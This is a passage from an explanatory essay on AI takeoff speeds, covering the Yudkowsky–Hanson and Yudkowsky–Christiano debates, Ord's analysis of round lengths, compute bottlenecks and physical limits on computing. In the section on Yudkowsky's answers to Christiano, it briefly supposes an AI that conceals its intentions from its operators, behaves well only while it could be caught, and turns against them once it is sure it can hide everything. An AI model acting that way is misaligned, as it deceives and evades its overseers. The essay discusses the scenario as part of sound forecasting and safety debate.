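Yudkowsky called the case where the factor is well below one an "intelligence fizzle". In many computing problems, each further step of improvement takes several times as much work as the last. If an AI's gain is only the logarithm of the work it puts in, 1,000 units of work bring a gain of 6.91 units, and reinvesting this gain raises the total gain by less than a hundredth of a unit. Millions of copies of a brilliant mathematician would then achieve little more than one. In Yudkowsky's scenario, AI isn't worth its cost for most skilled work, and life goes on much as before.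 This picture of AI's usefulness has aged badly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026.

A factor just above one produces an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, even though people constantly reinvest what they discover. If AI is no different, growth speeds up gradually as AI does more of the work, and no single AI gets far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but didn't claim that Hanson would accept the description.

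He held the last position himself, expecting an intelligence explosion with a factor far above one. He argued that better brains do not seem to become drastically harder to find, since evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. And unlike people, an AI could use its discoveries to improve its own mind, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing more computing power. It would not have to wait for new chip factories, which correspond to the delayed neutrons in the reactor.

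Yudkowsky called his comparison of the intervals "incredibly oversimplified". The comparison is also evidence about what natural selection could find by small steps from an ape's brain. Engineers who start from a language model may face very different problems. He proposed that each side write down its return curve precisely enough that historical evidence could refute it. The later work on *λ* and *β* has begun to do this for software efficiency, but not for intelligence itself.

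### The case for diminishing returns

Under the proportionality thesis, which David Chalmers (2010) set out in *The Singularity*, a system that is 10% more intelligent can design a successor that is 10% more intelligent again, and the gains continue indefinitely. If the second gain is only 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, the total gain levels off at about 21%. Chalmers thought that the gains were more likely to grow than to shrink. He gave the example of Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer although the difference between his abilities and an average person's was small on any broad scale of intelligence.

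The philosopher David Thorstad replied in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that such a strong claim about growth needs much stronger evidence. He gave several reasons to expect diminishing returns. Ideas get harder to find, as the growing number of researchers needed to sustain Moore's law shows. Any one slow step can hold up the rest, and physics limits how far hardware can improve. He also noted that in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, performance has improved roughly linearly while computing power has grown exponentially.

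Models based on Jones's equation already use *β* to account for ideas getting harder to find. The measurements behind Moore's law come from human researchers, whose numbers did not rise automatically with every improvement in chips. In a loop where the number of researchers did rise this way, *β* would still slow progress, but growth could accelerate if *λ* were larger than *β*. So an explosion is still possible when ideas get harder to find, but Good was wrong to take one for granted.

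Thorstad's point about chess is harder to answer, because the answer depends on how we measure progress. Erdil and colleagues treat about 100 points on the chess rating scale as equivalent to a doubling of efficiency, so a program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in rating but exponentially in efficiency. Efficiency is the right measure for the number of AI researchers, since halving the cost of each one allows twice as many. But if progress depends mainly on how good the best researcher is, something like the rating may be a better measure, and Thorstad's objection is then stronger.

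François Chollet, an AI researcher who later created the ARC tests of machine reasoning, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that a brain cannot raise its intelligence on its own, because what people can do depends on their bodies, surroundings and the tools and knowledge of their civilisation. In his view, even the most gifted people rarely achieve vastly more than others. He also argued that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet its progress looks roughly linear although the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

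Yudkowsky replied that a chimpanzee raised among people has the same surroundings and tools as they do but does not become a scientist. He also held that the record of science lacks the loop he was writing about, because scientists' brains stay the same.

This reply leaves Chollet's point about surroundings largely intact. Although a chimpanzee may be held back by its brain, a very capable AI might be limited by laboratories, data and other people's work. Hard problems would then lower the AI's research return even if it could redesign its own mind, because most of its results would still have to come from the same slow experiments.

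## What limits the speed of a self-improving AI

If an AI has to wait for slow experiments, each round of self-improvement takes longer, however much it learns along the way. Ord argues that whether growth can become singular depends largely on the length of each round, or generation time, and much less on the size of each improvement.

### Why the length of a round matters

Real loops move in steps, whereas the power-law equation treats improvement as continuous, with each gain immediately helping with the next. Ord compares real loops to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the howl grows louder in steps of that length. Similarly, an AI company has to finish a better model before it can use it for research.

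Suppose each round takes six months, and an AI with capability *A* gains *A*² per round. Starting from 1, it reaches 2 after six months, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after two and a half years, about 3.3 million. This growth is extremely fast, but *A* is finite at every date, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. If the same rule worked continuously, *A* would reach infinity after six months, when the step-by-step version has only doubled.

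A loop of fixed length can therefore never produce singular growth, and neither can one whose rounds shorten only to some minimum. Ord proved exactly what singular growth requires. If *T*ₙ is the length of the *n*th round and Δ*A*ₙ is the gain in that round, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

Σ*T*ₙ converges and Σ Δ*A*ₙ diverges to +∞

For growth to be singular, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time, and their gains have to add up without limit. Larger gains cannot make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. If the rounds last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so growth is not singular even if every round multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. But if the *n*th round lasts 1/*n*^1.01 years, all the rounds fit into about 100 years, and growth is singular even if the gains are only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

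In practice, the growth that never becomes singular would be far faster in this comparison. Starting from 1, *A* would rise to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with more than 600 digits, all in just over two years. In the singular case, the first million rounds would take 13 years and raise *A* by only about 14. So knowing whether growth is singular does little to help us predict its speed on any timescale that matters to people.

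There is also a class of growth between exponential and singular, and Ord's example is

d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*

The number of AI researchers, *A*, could grow at an ever-rising percentage rate without reaching infinity. This could happen if each researcher benefits a little from everyone else's work, so that each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of *A*. The number of zeros in *A* then doubles at regular intervals, taking *A* from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Only a narrow family of continuous equations behaves like this. But if each round of improvement must take some minimum time, all faster-than-exponential growth stays finite, so Ord regards finite but faster-than-exponential growth as the default outcome of an explosion.

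### Solomonoff's example

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a simple case in which each round of improvement is shorter than the last. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. Like Yudkowsky's engineers who run on their own chips, they work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes half as long. The doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total, at which point the speed is infinite.

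The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that computer speed doesn't have to double each generation for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. It is enough for the *n*th generation to be *n*² times as fast as the first, but *n* times as fast is too slow.

If a round can never take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips, the first five doublings are unaffected. They still take 46½ months and make the computers 32 times as fast. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, and so does every doubling after it. Growth is exponential from then on, at about 4,000-fold a year.

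| Shortest possible round | Speed after 4 years | After 5 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | | |
| 1 month | 64 times | 260,000 times | 1 billion times |
| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times | 256 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 16 times | 32 times |

Any minimum time per round of self-improvement rules out infinite growth in a finite period, but how long that minimum is matters much more than whether there is one. With a minimum of one month, nobody could keep up with the growth, while a minimum of one year would give people time to study each generation before the next one arrived.

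### How fast real loops could run

The loops that could improve AI differ enormously in length. Ord gives examples that range from seconds to decades:

- An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds.
- A better way to train the next model takes months to pay off.
- A successor to EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chips, could take decades.

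Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon, because they leave the model itself unchanged. A slower loop then sets the pace of further progress, much as delayed neutrons limited how fast the reaction in Fermi's reactor could grow.

Training is probably the most important of these waits. Chan and colleagues report that the training runs of leading models can take three months or more. Companies can avoid some of the delay by training an existing model further instead of starting again, and more efficient methods could bring a model to a given level of ability sooner. Nobody knows how much time either approach can save.

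If each round multiplies *A* by the same factor, and rounds can shorten only so far, an explosion would go through four phases on Ord's account:

1. People do the research, and *A* grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
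4. *A* approaches some ceiling and levels off.

If each round added a fixed amount instead, the third phase would be a straight line. Ord warns that none of this makes self-improvement safe. If AI simply made research ten times as fast, the curve would keep its old shape, but each year would bring a decade's progress.

### Computing power and experiments

Shorter rounds help only if the AI has enough computing power to use them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three activities that could each be slowed by a shortage of computing power, holding back progress: training new models, running AI researchers, and running experiments. A company that uses more of its computers to run AI researchers has fewer left for testing their ideas.

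According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI companies already devote most of their spending on computing to research and development. The computing power behind each leading model could keep growing at its current rate until about 2030. But new chips and data centres take years to build, so a self-improvement loop that runs in months would have to rely mostly on existing computers.

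Research labour would be far more plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, the computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. The leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers, so their research labour might grow about 10,000-fold.

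How much extra AI research labour speeds up progress depends on whether labour can replace experiments. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a week, and AI raises its research labour a hundredfold while its computing power stays the same. If researchers can learn only from experiments, and already make full use of those 100, progress doesn't speed up at all. Labour and computing power are then perfect complements, like drivers and buses. If researchers can instead work out by careful reasoning what an experiment would have shown, the two are substitutes, and the extra labour speeds up progress a great deal.

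Economists often describe the cases in between with one formula:

pace = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *K* is computing power and *L* is labour, both set to 1 at the start. *ρ* is 1 when the two are perfect substitutes and falls towards minus infinity as they become perfect complements. At *ρ* = 0 the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*.

| *ρ* | Pace with 100 times the labour | Highest possible pace, with unlimited labour |
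|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | No limit |
| 0 | 10 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 6 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Minus infinity (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 |

When *ρ* is below zero, the pace has a maximum that no amount of labour can exceed. Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that implies a *ρ* of about −0.4. If AI research were similar, Epoch argued, an explosion would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

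Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, gives several reasons to doubt that factories are a good guide:

- The ratio of labour to machines in such studies typically varies only about twofold, while in an explosion labour would grow thousands of times.
- The studies measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. Eight AI researchers in a small survey gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best instead of its average.
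- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the same computers can run more of them.
- A maximum pace below about ten times today's seems implausible, given how much an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could do to design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early.

Forethought concluded that *ρ* is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that compute bottlenecks would therefore matter little early in an explosion. But this range is based on judgement rather than measurement, and the exact value of *ρ* starts to matter fairly soon. If labour grew 10,000-fold, progress would be 15 times as fast with a *ρ* of −0.2 and 100 times as fast with a *ρ* of 0. Forethought estimated a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

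### What the companies' own data show

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* bases its two conflicting results on how AI companies responded to changing prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, that suggests one can replace the other. The paper measures this substitutability with *σ*, which equals 1/(1 − *ρ*). Computing power and researchers are substitutes if *σ* is above one and complements if it is below one.

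The baseline estimate of *σ* was 2.58, which makes labour and computing power good substitutes. A second estimate replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown so much that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than pay. The second estimate of *σ* was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements. Better algorithms would not help in that case, because they make the experiments and the largest models more efficient in the same proportion.

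Both results come from only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for the computing power that companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what went into training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That implies the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. Forethought had argued that the number the whole world could run fell sharply over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing power. If the same happened at the leading companies, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong.

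Forethought also concluded that a shortage of near-frontier experiments cannot have been holding progress back, because algorithms kept improving even as such experiments became rarer. However, the improvement may still have depended on ever larger training runs if it came from ideas like the transformer, which help large models most.

An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed or replaced one improvement at a time in small models and measured how much more computing the model then needed to perform as well. Most improvements saved less than half the computing. Together, the improvements they tested increased the training efficiency of small models by less than a factor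 of ten, and they estimated that untested improvements would add less than another factor of ten.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress in improvements whose benefit grows with scale. The largest was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. They calculated that this switch, together with a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, explains 88% of the progress they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

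This supports the suspicion that the historical record overstates what new algorithms could do without more computers. But the 88% figure depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest model tested had only 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while leading models are thousands of times larger.

Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, and better AI researchers might learn to predict more. If they can't, limited computing power could stop an intelligence explosion soon after it starts.

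### Work that AI cannot do

Even with unlimited computing power, tasks that still need people could hold up the rest. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose AI does 90% of research work 100 times as fast as people. The whole job becomes about nine times as fast, since the other 10% now takes up most of the time. Even an infinitely fast AI would make the whole job only ten times as fast. If AI did 99% of the work 100 times as fast, the whole job would be about 50 times as fast.

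The same arithmetic applies to the length of a round. If a company spends nine months designing a model and three months training it, instant design would shorten the round from a year to three months. To go any faster, the company would have to shorten the training.

Amdahl's law assumes that extra work on one task can never make up for too little on another. Tadepalli assumes that it partly can. A team short of human judgement might, for instance, test ten versions of an idea instead of choosing the best one in advance. People whose tasks AI has taken over also move to the tasks that remain. The table compares the highest possible research output under the two assumptions, as a multiple of what people alone would produce. The figures for Tadepalli's model use his chosen value of 0.61 for how well tasks can replace one another. A value of 0 would give Amdahl's figures.

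| Share of tasks AI can do | Highest output under Amdahl's law | Highest output in Tadepalli's model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

Reaching these upper limits would take unlimited AI labour, and Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Still, the columns differ so much that we can conclude little from the share of tasks alone. If humans still do ten per cent of the work, research could be limited to ten times its old output or to hundreds of times.

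The limit also rises as AI learns to do more, so Tadepalli's model allows runaway growth even though humans always do some of the work. Chan and colleagues cite a similar result for a model that includes both software and hardware, but note that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

### Data, and goals that are hard to check

According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People can also write examples for a model to copy, but they may struggle to produce useful ones for an AI that is better than they are.

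Companies have partly got round this in mathematics and programming. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The model thus produces its own training data. Much of AI research suits this method, because an AI can change a piece of training code and measure whether it runs faster.

The method works less well when nobody can check an answer quickly. A biologist may need months of laboratory work to test an idea, and the result may still be unclear. A research director may not know for years whether a new line of work was worth starting. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not make current systems good at tasks like these, which have no clear scoring procedure.

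An AI could therefore improve rapidly at some things and hardly at all at others. In the same paper on recursive self-improvement, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as doing well on tests of AI research, from the broad ones that most economically valuable work requires. If the feedback loop improved only narrow capabilities, AI research might speed up without much effect on the rest of the economy. The loop could also stall if further progress in AI research needed some of the broad capabilities.

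A measure of ability can even reach infinity without the AI becoming unlimited in any other sense. Ord gives the example of the average time between an AI's mistakes on some kind of task. If the AI stops making mistakes, this time becomes infinite, but its success rate has only risen to 100%.

### What physics allows

Some limit must eventually stop the growth, though it might be well below what physics allows. Ord lists several possible limits, including the best possible silicon chip and the best neural network that could run on it. Growth might also stop earlier because of a weakness in the AI that started it. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, and could not predict a chaotic system such as the weather far in advance.

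Physics sets firmer limits on computing itself. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second on 16-bit numbers and uses 700 watts, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per calculation. If each calculation erases about 1,000 bits, which is a rough guess, Landauer's limit is around 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per calculation. The H100 uses about 240,000 times as much. Newer chips are more efficient, but the gap is still very large.

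A 240,000-fold improvement is about 18 doublings, which would take 36 years if energy efficiency doubled every two years. In Solomonoff's example with a minimum of one month per round, 18 doublings take five years. Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information, so a reversible computer, which erases almost nothing, could in principle use less energy, although nobody has built one that is practical for AI.

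Other limits are even further away. Hans Bremermann calculated in the 1960s that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. He derived this from Einstein's relation between mass and energy and the quantum limit on how fast a system can change. Seth Lloyd reached a similar figure in 2000, about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. His "ultimate laptop" would have to turn all its mass into energy and would be as hot as a nuclear explosion. A chip that weighs about a kilogram, casing included, and performs 10¹⁸ single-bit operations a second is roughly 10³² times slower.

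Electricity would become scarce long before any of these limits mattered. According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), the largest training runs of 2026 take about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, and that number has been growing about 3.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2035, the largest run would take about 2.5 × 10³¹ calculations. Running it on H100s at full speed would use about 5,000 terawatt-hours, roughly a sixth of the electricity the world now generates in a year. The computing power used for training therefore cannot keep growing at this rate for another decade unless chips become far more efficient.

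Physical limits on computing also don't determine how much an AI could do with each calculation. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a thirtieth of what one H100 chip uses, so current AI is probably far from the best possible. Physical limits would not keep a self-improving AI to a human pace. If anything does, it is more likely to be training time, a shortage of computing power for experiments, or work that AI cannot yet do or check.

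Evolution and markets have different limits, partly because their results spread in different ways:

| | Evolution | Markets and human research | Self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a round | From under a day for some microbes to about 25 years for people | A fraction of a second for prices, years for factories, decades to train new researchers | Seconds for a scaffold, months for a new model, up to decades for new chip-making equipment |
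| What each step requires | An immediate advantage in reproduction, apart from changes that spread by chance | Someone willing to pay for the work until it is finished | Enough understanding to find an improvement, and a way to test it |
| How improvements spread | From parents to offspring | Through sales, imitation and teaching | By copying files, often within minutes |
| Scarcest input | Differences in reproduction for selection to act on | Able people, and time for experiments | Probably computing power for experiments, and people for the remaining tasks |
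| What stays mostly fixed | The way variation and selection work, with rare exceptions such as sex | Human brains | The speed of physical experiments and, in the short run, the supply of chips |
| What ends fast growth | Stronger selection brings little extra gain, and mutations damage existing genes | Ideas get harder to find, and the number of researchers stops growing | Rounds reach their minimum length, then ability reaches a ceiling |

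## Whether the rise would come as a jump or as a smooth acceleration

Slow training runs and scarce chips would hold back a self-improving AI, but progress could still come in jumps if one new system turned out far better than the last. We can measure such a break from the earlier trend, called a discontinuity, by how long that trend would have taken to reach the same point. If the best score on a test has been rising by two points a year and a new system adds 20 points at once, the discontinuity equals ten years of progress.

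Growth can be fast without being discontinuous. If the amount of research done by AI doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, but its graph would be a smooth exponential curve. A discontinuity can also occur without rapid growth afterwards. If someone built a tower twice as tall as any other, the record height would jump, but the next record might take a century.

Whether growth looks like a jump or a smooth acceleration depends partly on how often we measure it. The neutron level in Fermi's pile doubled every two minutes, which looked like a smooth climb on the chart recorder but would have looked like a jump to someone who read the instruments once a day.

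Whether the rise looks like a jump also depends on what we measure, because ability can rise steadily while its results change all at once. An athlete who adds a centimetre a week to her long jump can land in a ditch one week and clear it the next.

### Five sources of sudden change

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* and a follow-up post, both from November 2008, Yudkowsky gave five reasons to expect sudden changes in a mind that improves itself.

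In a cascade, one improvement leads to another of a different kind. Farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing. Farming also produced enough spare food to let some people spend their whole lives on one subject. Yudkowsky suspected that writing and specialisation did more for the growth of knowledge than the larger population did. A cascade can produce a sharp change even when the effort behind it stays constant, because each improvement happens to make the next one possible.

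In a cycle, the same kind of step repeats, and the output of one round is the input of the next. In Fermi's pile, pulling one rod out a little further turned a reaction that levelled off into one that kept climbing. An AI cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so Yudkowsky did not expect its growth to be as regular as the pile's. He thought we could still ask about its average multiplication factor.

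An insight is knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Yudkowsky expected programmers with insights into intelligence to gain a sudden advantage over others. He also expected an AI's growth to jump when it became able to work on the theory of AI itself. But Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently within about ten years of each other, so even a great insight may not give one group a long lead.

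Yudkowsky's fourth source is recursion. He imagined a computer mouse that raised its inventor's IQ by one point with every click, which would have made Engelbart's project very different.

He used "magic", the last of the five, to mean results that nobody can foresee. Victorians predicting the future might have thought of flying machines and gigantic engines, but were unlikely to think of nanotechnology. People have surprised their ancestors this much without any change in their brains, so he expected a smarter mind to find larger jumps than he could imagine. However, the unforeseen can also include obstacles, so this is a reason to be less certain about the future rather than to expect a jump.

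One reader objected that the story of Fermi's pile contained nothing Hanson would deny. Fermi had an exact theory, the reader said, while Yudkowsky was giving general warnings that forecasts can fail. Another reader replied that Hanson had no exact theory either, only a rough trend line through a few historical events. Both readers had a point. The five sources show how sudden change could happen, but they don't establish how likely it is.

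### From chimpanzees to people

Yudkowsky's most important evidence is the difference between people and chimpanzees. By his figure, the two species share 95% of their genetic material, and their lines separated only a few million years ago. Yet people have flown to the Moon, while chimpanzees have made less than a tenth of the progress needed to do so.

He argued from this as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who were good at things like chipping flint axes, carrying water and outwitting one another.
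2. It never selected anyone for skill in nuclear physics, chemistry or metallurgy.
3. The same brains nevertheless turned out to be able to learn all of these subjects and build a nuclear power station.
4. Selection can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, so a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must be enough to open up a huge range of abilities at once.

If such a change exists for brains, AI developers might come across something similar. Yudkowsky guessed that the human change was a cascade in which our ancestors became better at predicting one another, which helped them to understand themselves, which helped language to develop. Language would then have made politics possible, giving an advantage to those who could outwit their rivals. He admitted that he could not speak with authority about this, and that there is little fossil evidence for the order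 of events.

The best-known reply is *Takeoff speeds* (2018) by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. Christiano thought a sudden rise less likely than a gradual one. He considered the chimpanzee case the best argument for a sudden rise, but still a weak one, because natural selection was not optimising for the ability that jumped. It favours whatever helps individuals leave offspring now, and our capacity for science was almost an accidental by-product. Chimpanzees were therefore under no selection pressure to become even slightly better at science.

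AI companies, by contrast, want their systems to be useful. If a company had an AI at the chimpanzee's stage, it would try hard to get valuable work out of it, and the result would look nothing like a chimpanzee. On this view, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is so wide because nobody was trying to fill it.

In an online debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky replied that the different aims of people and natural selection may change the route but not which designs are possible. Natural selection produced a very general kind of mind as a by-product, so people might produce one too, perhaps before weaker AI has had time to transform the economy. He granted that AI was already taking a somewhat different route, since the language model GPT-3 could do many things shallowly, without a chimpanzee's depth. But he warned against assuming that something halfway between such systems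 and people would appear merely because we can imagine it.

Events since then favour Christiano on this point. Language models now write most of the code at some AI companies, although people still direct the research. An AI can evidently be very useful while it is much less general than a person. AI has therefore not gone straight from the chimpanzee's level of usefulness to ours, although a later jump is still possible.

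The human case is also weaker evidence about the speed of a rise in capability than about its size. People with brains much like ours lived as foragers for most of the past 300,000 years, and most of what now separates us from chimpanzees accumulated after the start of farming. Yudkowsky pointed out that 10,000 years is an instant in evolutionary time, and suggested that on AI's shorter timescale, a system mediocre at self-improvement might appear a month before one that is great at it. But nobody knows how to convert evolutionary time into AI development time, and a different conversion could turn the month into years.

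### Hanson's case for many small innovations

In the 2008 debate, Hanson's account of past growth eras suggested that a much faster one might follow, but he doubted that a single AI project could start small and quickly outgrow everyone else.

Hanson expected AI to improve gradually, partly because he thought innovation mostly comes in small pieces from many people, so no single step changes the total by much. He had given the same reason for Engelbart's limited success. He thought this would hold for AI because he leaned towards Lenat's view that a capable mind depends mainly on how much it knows.

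He also stressed that innovators share what they find. Companies sell their products, license their inventions and lose staff to competitors, and rivals copy what works. Britain industrialised first, but other countries soon adopted its machines and methods.

How quickly one project could catch up with the rest of the world depends on how much others copy its discoveries. Suppose it starts with one ten-thousandth of the research capacity of everyone else combined. If it doubles its capacity every month and keeps its discoveries to itself, so that everyone else's capacity stays constant, it catches up after a little more than 13 doublings, or just over a year. If others copy enough to double every two months, it takes more than two years. If they copy everything immediately, the project never catches up, even though research capacity is growing extremely fast everywhere.

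Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could share in this way. The improvements an AI makes to its own thinking might be useless to an AI with a different design, and its owners might keep them secret. Some of the evidence since 2008 supports Hanson. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and the other leading AI companies all adopted it. Several companies now have models of similar ability.

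The evidence favours Yudkowsky on another question, whether AI would advance separately in each field. He remarked in 2021 that Hanson had expected it to, and he regarded GPT-3's range as a refutation. The same general training method has produced models that can translate, write programs and prove theorems. This shows that progress can spread quickly from one subject to another, but not that it stays inside one company.

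### A weaker self-improver comes first

Christiano argues that the rise would be gradual. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build the worse version first. An AI slightly less capable than one that could transform the world would also have a very large effect, so weaker AIs should already have changed the world a great deal by the time the strongest one arrives.

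Christiano argued that before there is an AI that improves itself very quickly, there will be one that improves itself slowly. He and Yudkowsky discussed what this implies about the moment when AIs take over the work of improving AI. Suppose human researchers need a year to make AI twice as good, and AIs working alone would at first need a hundred years. As the AIs improve, that time falls to ten years, then two, then one, at which point they match the human researchers and start to overtake them. Their first doubling after the handover should therefore take about a year, not a week.

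Christiano compared this with human culture, which he said overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast, not after culture had become infinitely fast. Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory that was supposed to have happened. He doubted that anyone could plot such speeds on a common scale, and asked what the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress would be.

Christiano's argument for a smooth acceleration assumes that people put each weaker system to work as soon as it is useful. If they instead refused to use AI in AI research until long after it was good enough, and then changed their minds, he would expect a very sudden rise.

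To make the disagreement testable, Christiano predicted that world output would double over a four-year period that ended before the first one-year doubling began. World output now grows by about 3% a year, so it doubles roughly every 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, nearly twice China's pace during its fastest decades, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

Christiano called this prediction "slow takeoff", although the change could take only a few years, which makes it a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. A later post on the blog compares gradual AI progress to the side of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps at the scale of a millimetre but is still a terrible place to ski. It also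 describes a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes greatly superhuman within another year.

### Yudkowsky's answers to Christiano

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky accepted that there would be weaker systems first but denied that their effects would be almost as large. A design can have nearly all the right parts and still achieve very little. An hour before Fermi's pile became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining and produced hardly any power. No one launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and got a tenth of its transactions.

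A small gain in ability could change an AI's behaviour abruptly if it crossed a threshold outside the AI, such as the limit of what its operators can detect. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would have good reason to behave well, since they would probably catch it if it misbehaved. A slightly better AI, certain that it could hide everything, might act against them straight away.

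He also rejected world output as a measure. He said that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the delay comes from getting permission to use it. Similarly, even perfect translation software would not remove the laws that keep people from working abroad. He therefore expected useful AI to have little effect on economic growth until an AI became powerful enough to ignore the rules. In his main scenario, output grows by about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone.

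Christiano answered with the game of Go, one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples of a sudden advance. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, years earlier than many experts had expected. Christiano attributed much of the jump to money, because a large laboratory had taken over a problem that individual programmers used to work on. Big improvements are easier to make where nobody has spent much. He predicted that companies would invest hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars in AI before it became powerful enough to transform the world, and that few cheap, large gains would remain by then.

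Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that AI would earn and attract trillions before the end. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres for AI, so this part of Christiano's forecast looks right so far. The spending may not make jumps less likely, though, because it also lets a company test a new idea on an enormous scale soon after finding it.

They also disagreed about feedback. Yudkowsky said that mediocre and excellent self-improvers could behave as differently as nuclear piles with neutron multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. But even in a pile, the effects grow large before the factor reaches 1. At 0.999, a single neutron leads to a total of 1,000. AI research also differs from a pile because people and money keep it growing whatever the AI contributes. If the AI's share of the work rises gradually, its feedback adds to growth already under way, and there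 may be no particular day when growth suddenly speeds up.

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view was hard to test because it predicted extraordinary events at the end but nothing unusual before then. Yudkowsky replied that his more confident claims were about what happens once AI is well past human level. This position is consistent, but it means years of smooth progress count only weakly against him.

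### Breaks in the history of technology

Christiano believed that the historical record mostly supported him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The research group AI Impacts checked how common such exceptions are by examining 38 trends, such as building height, bridge span and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. For each advance, it calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain.

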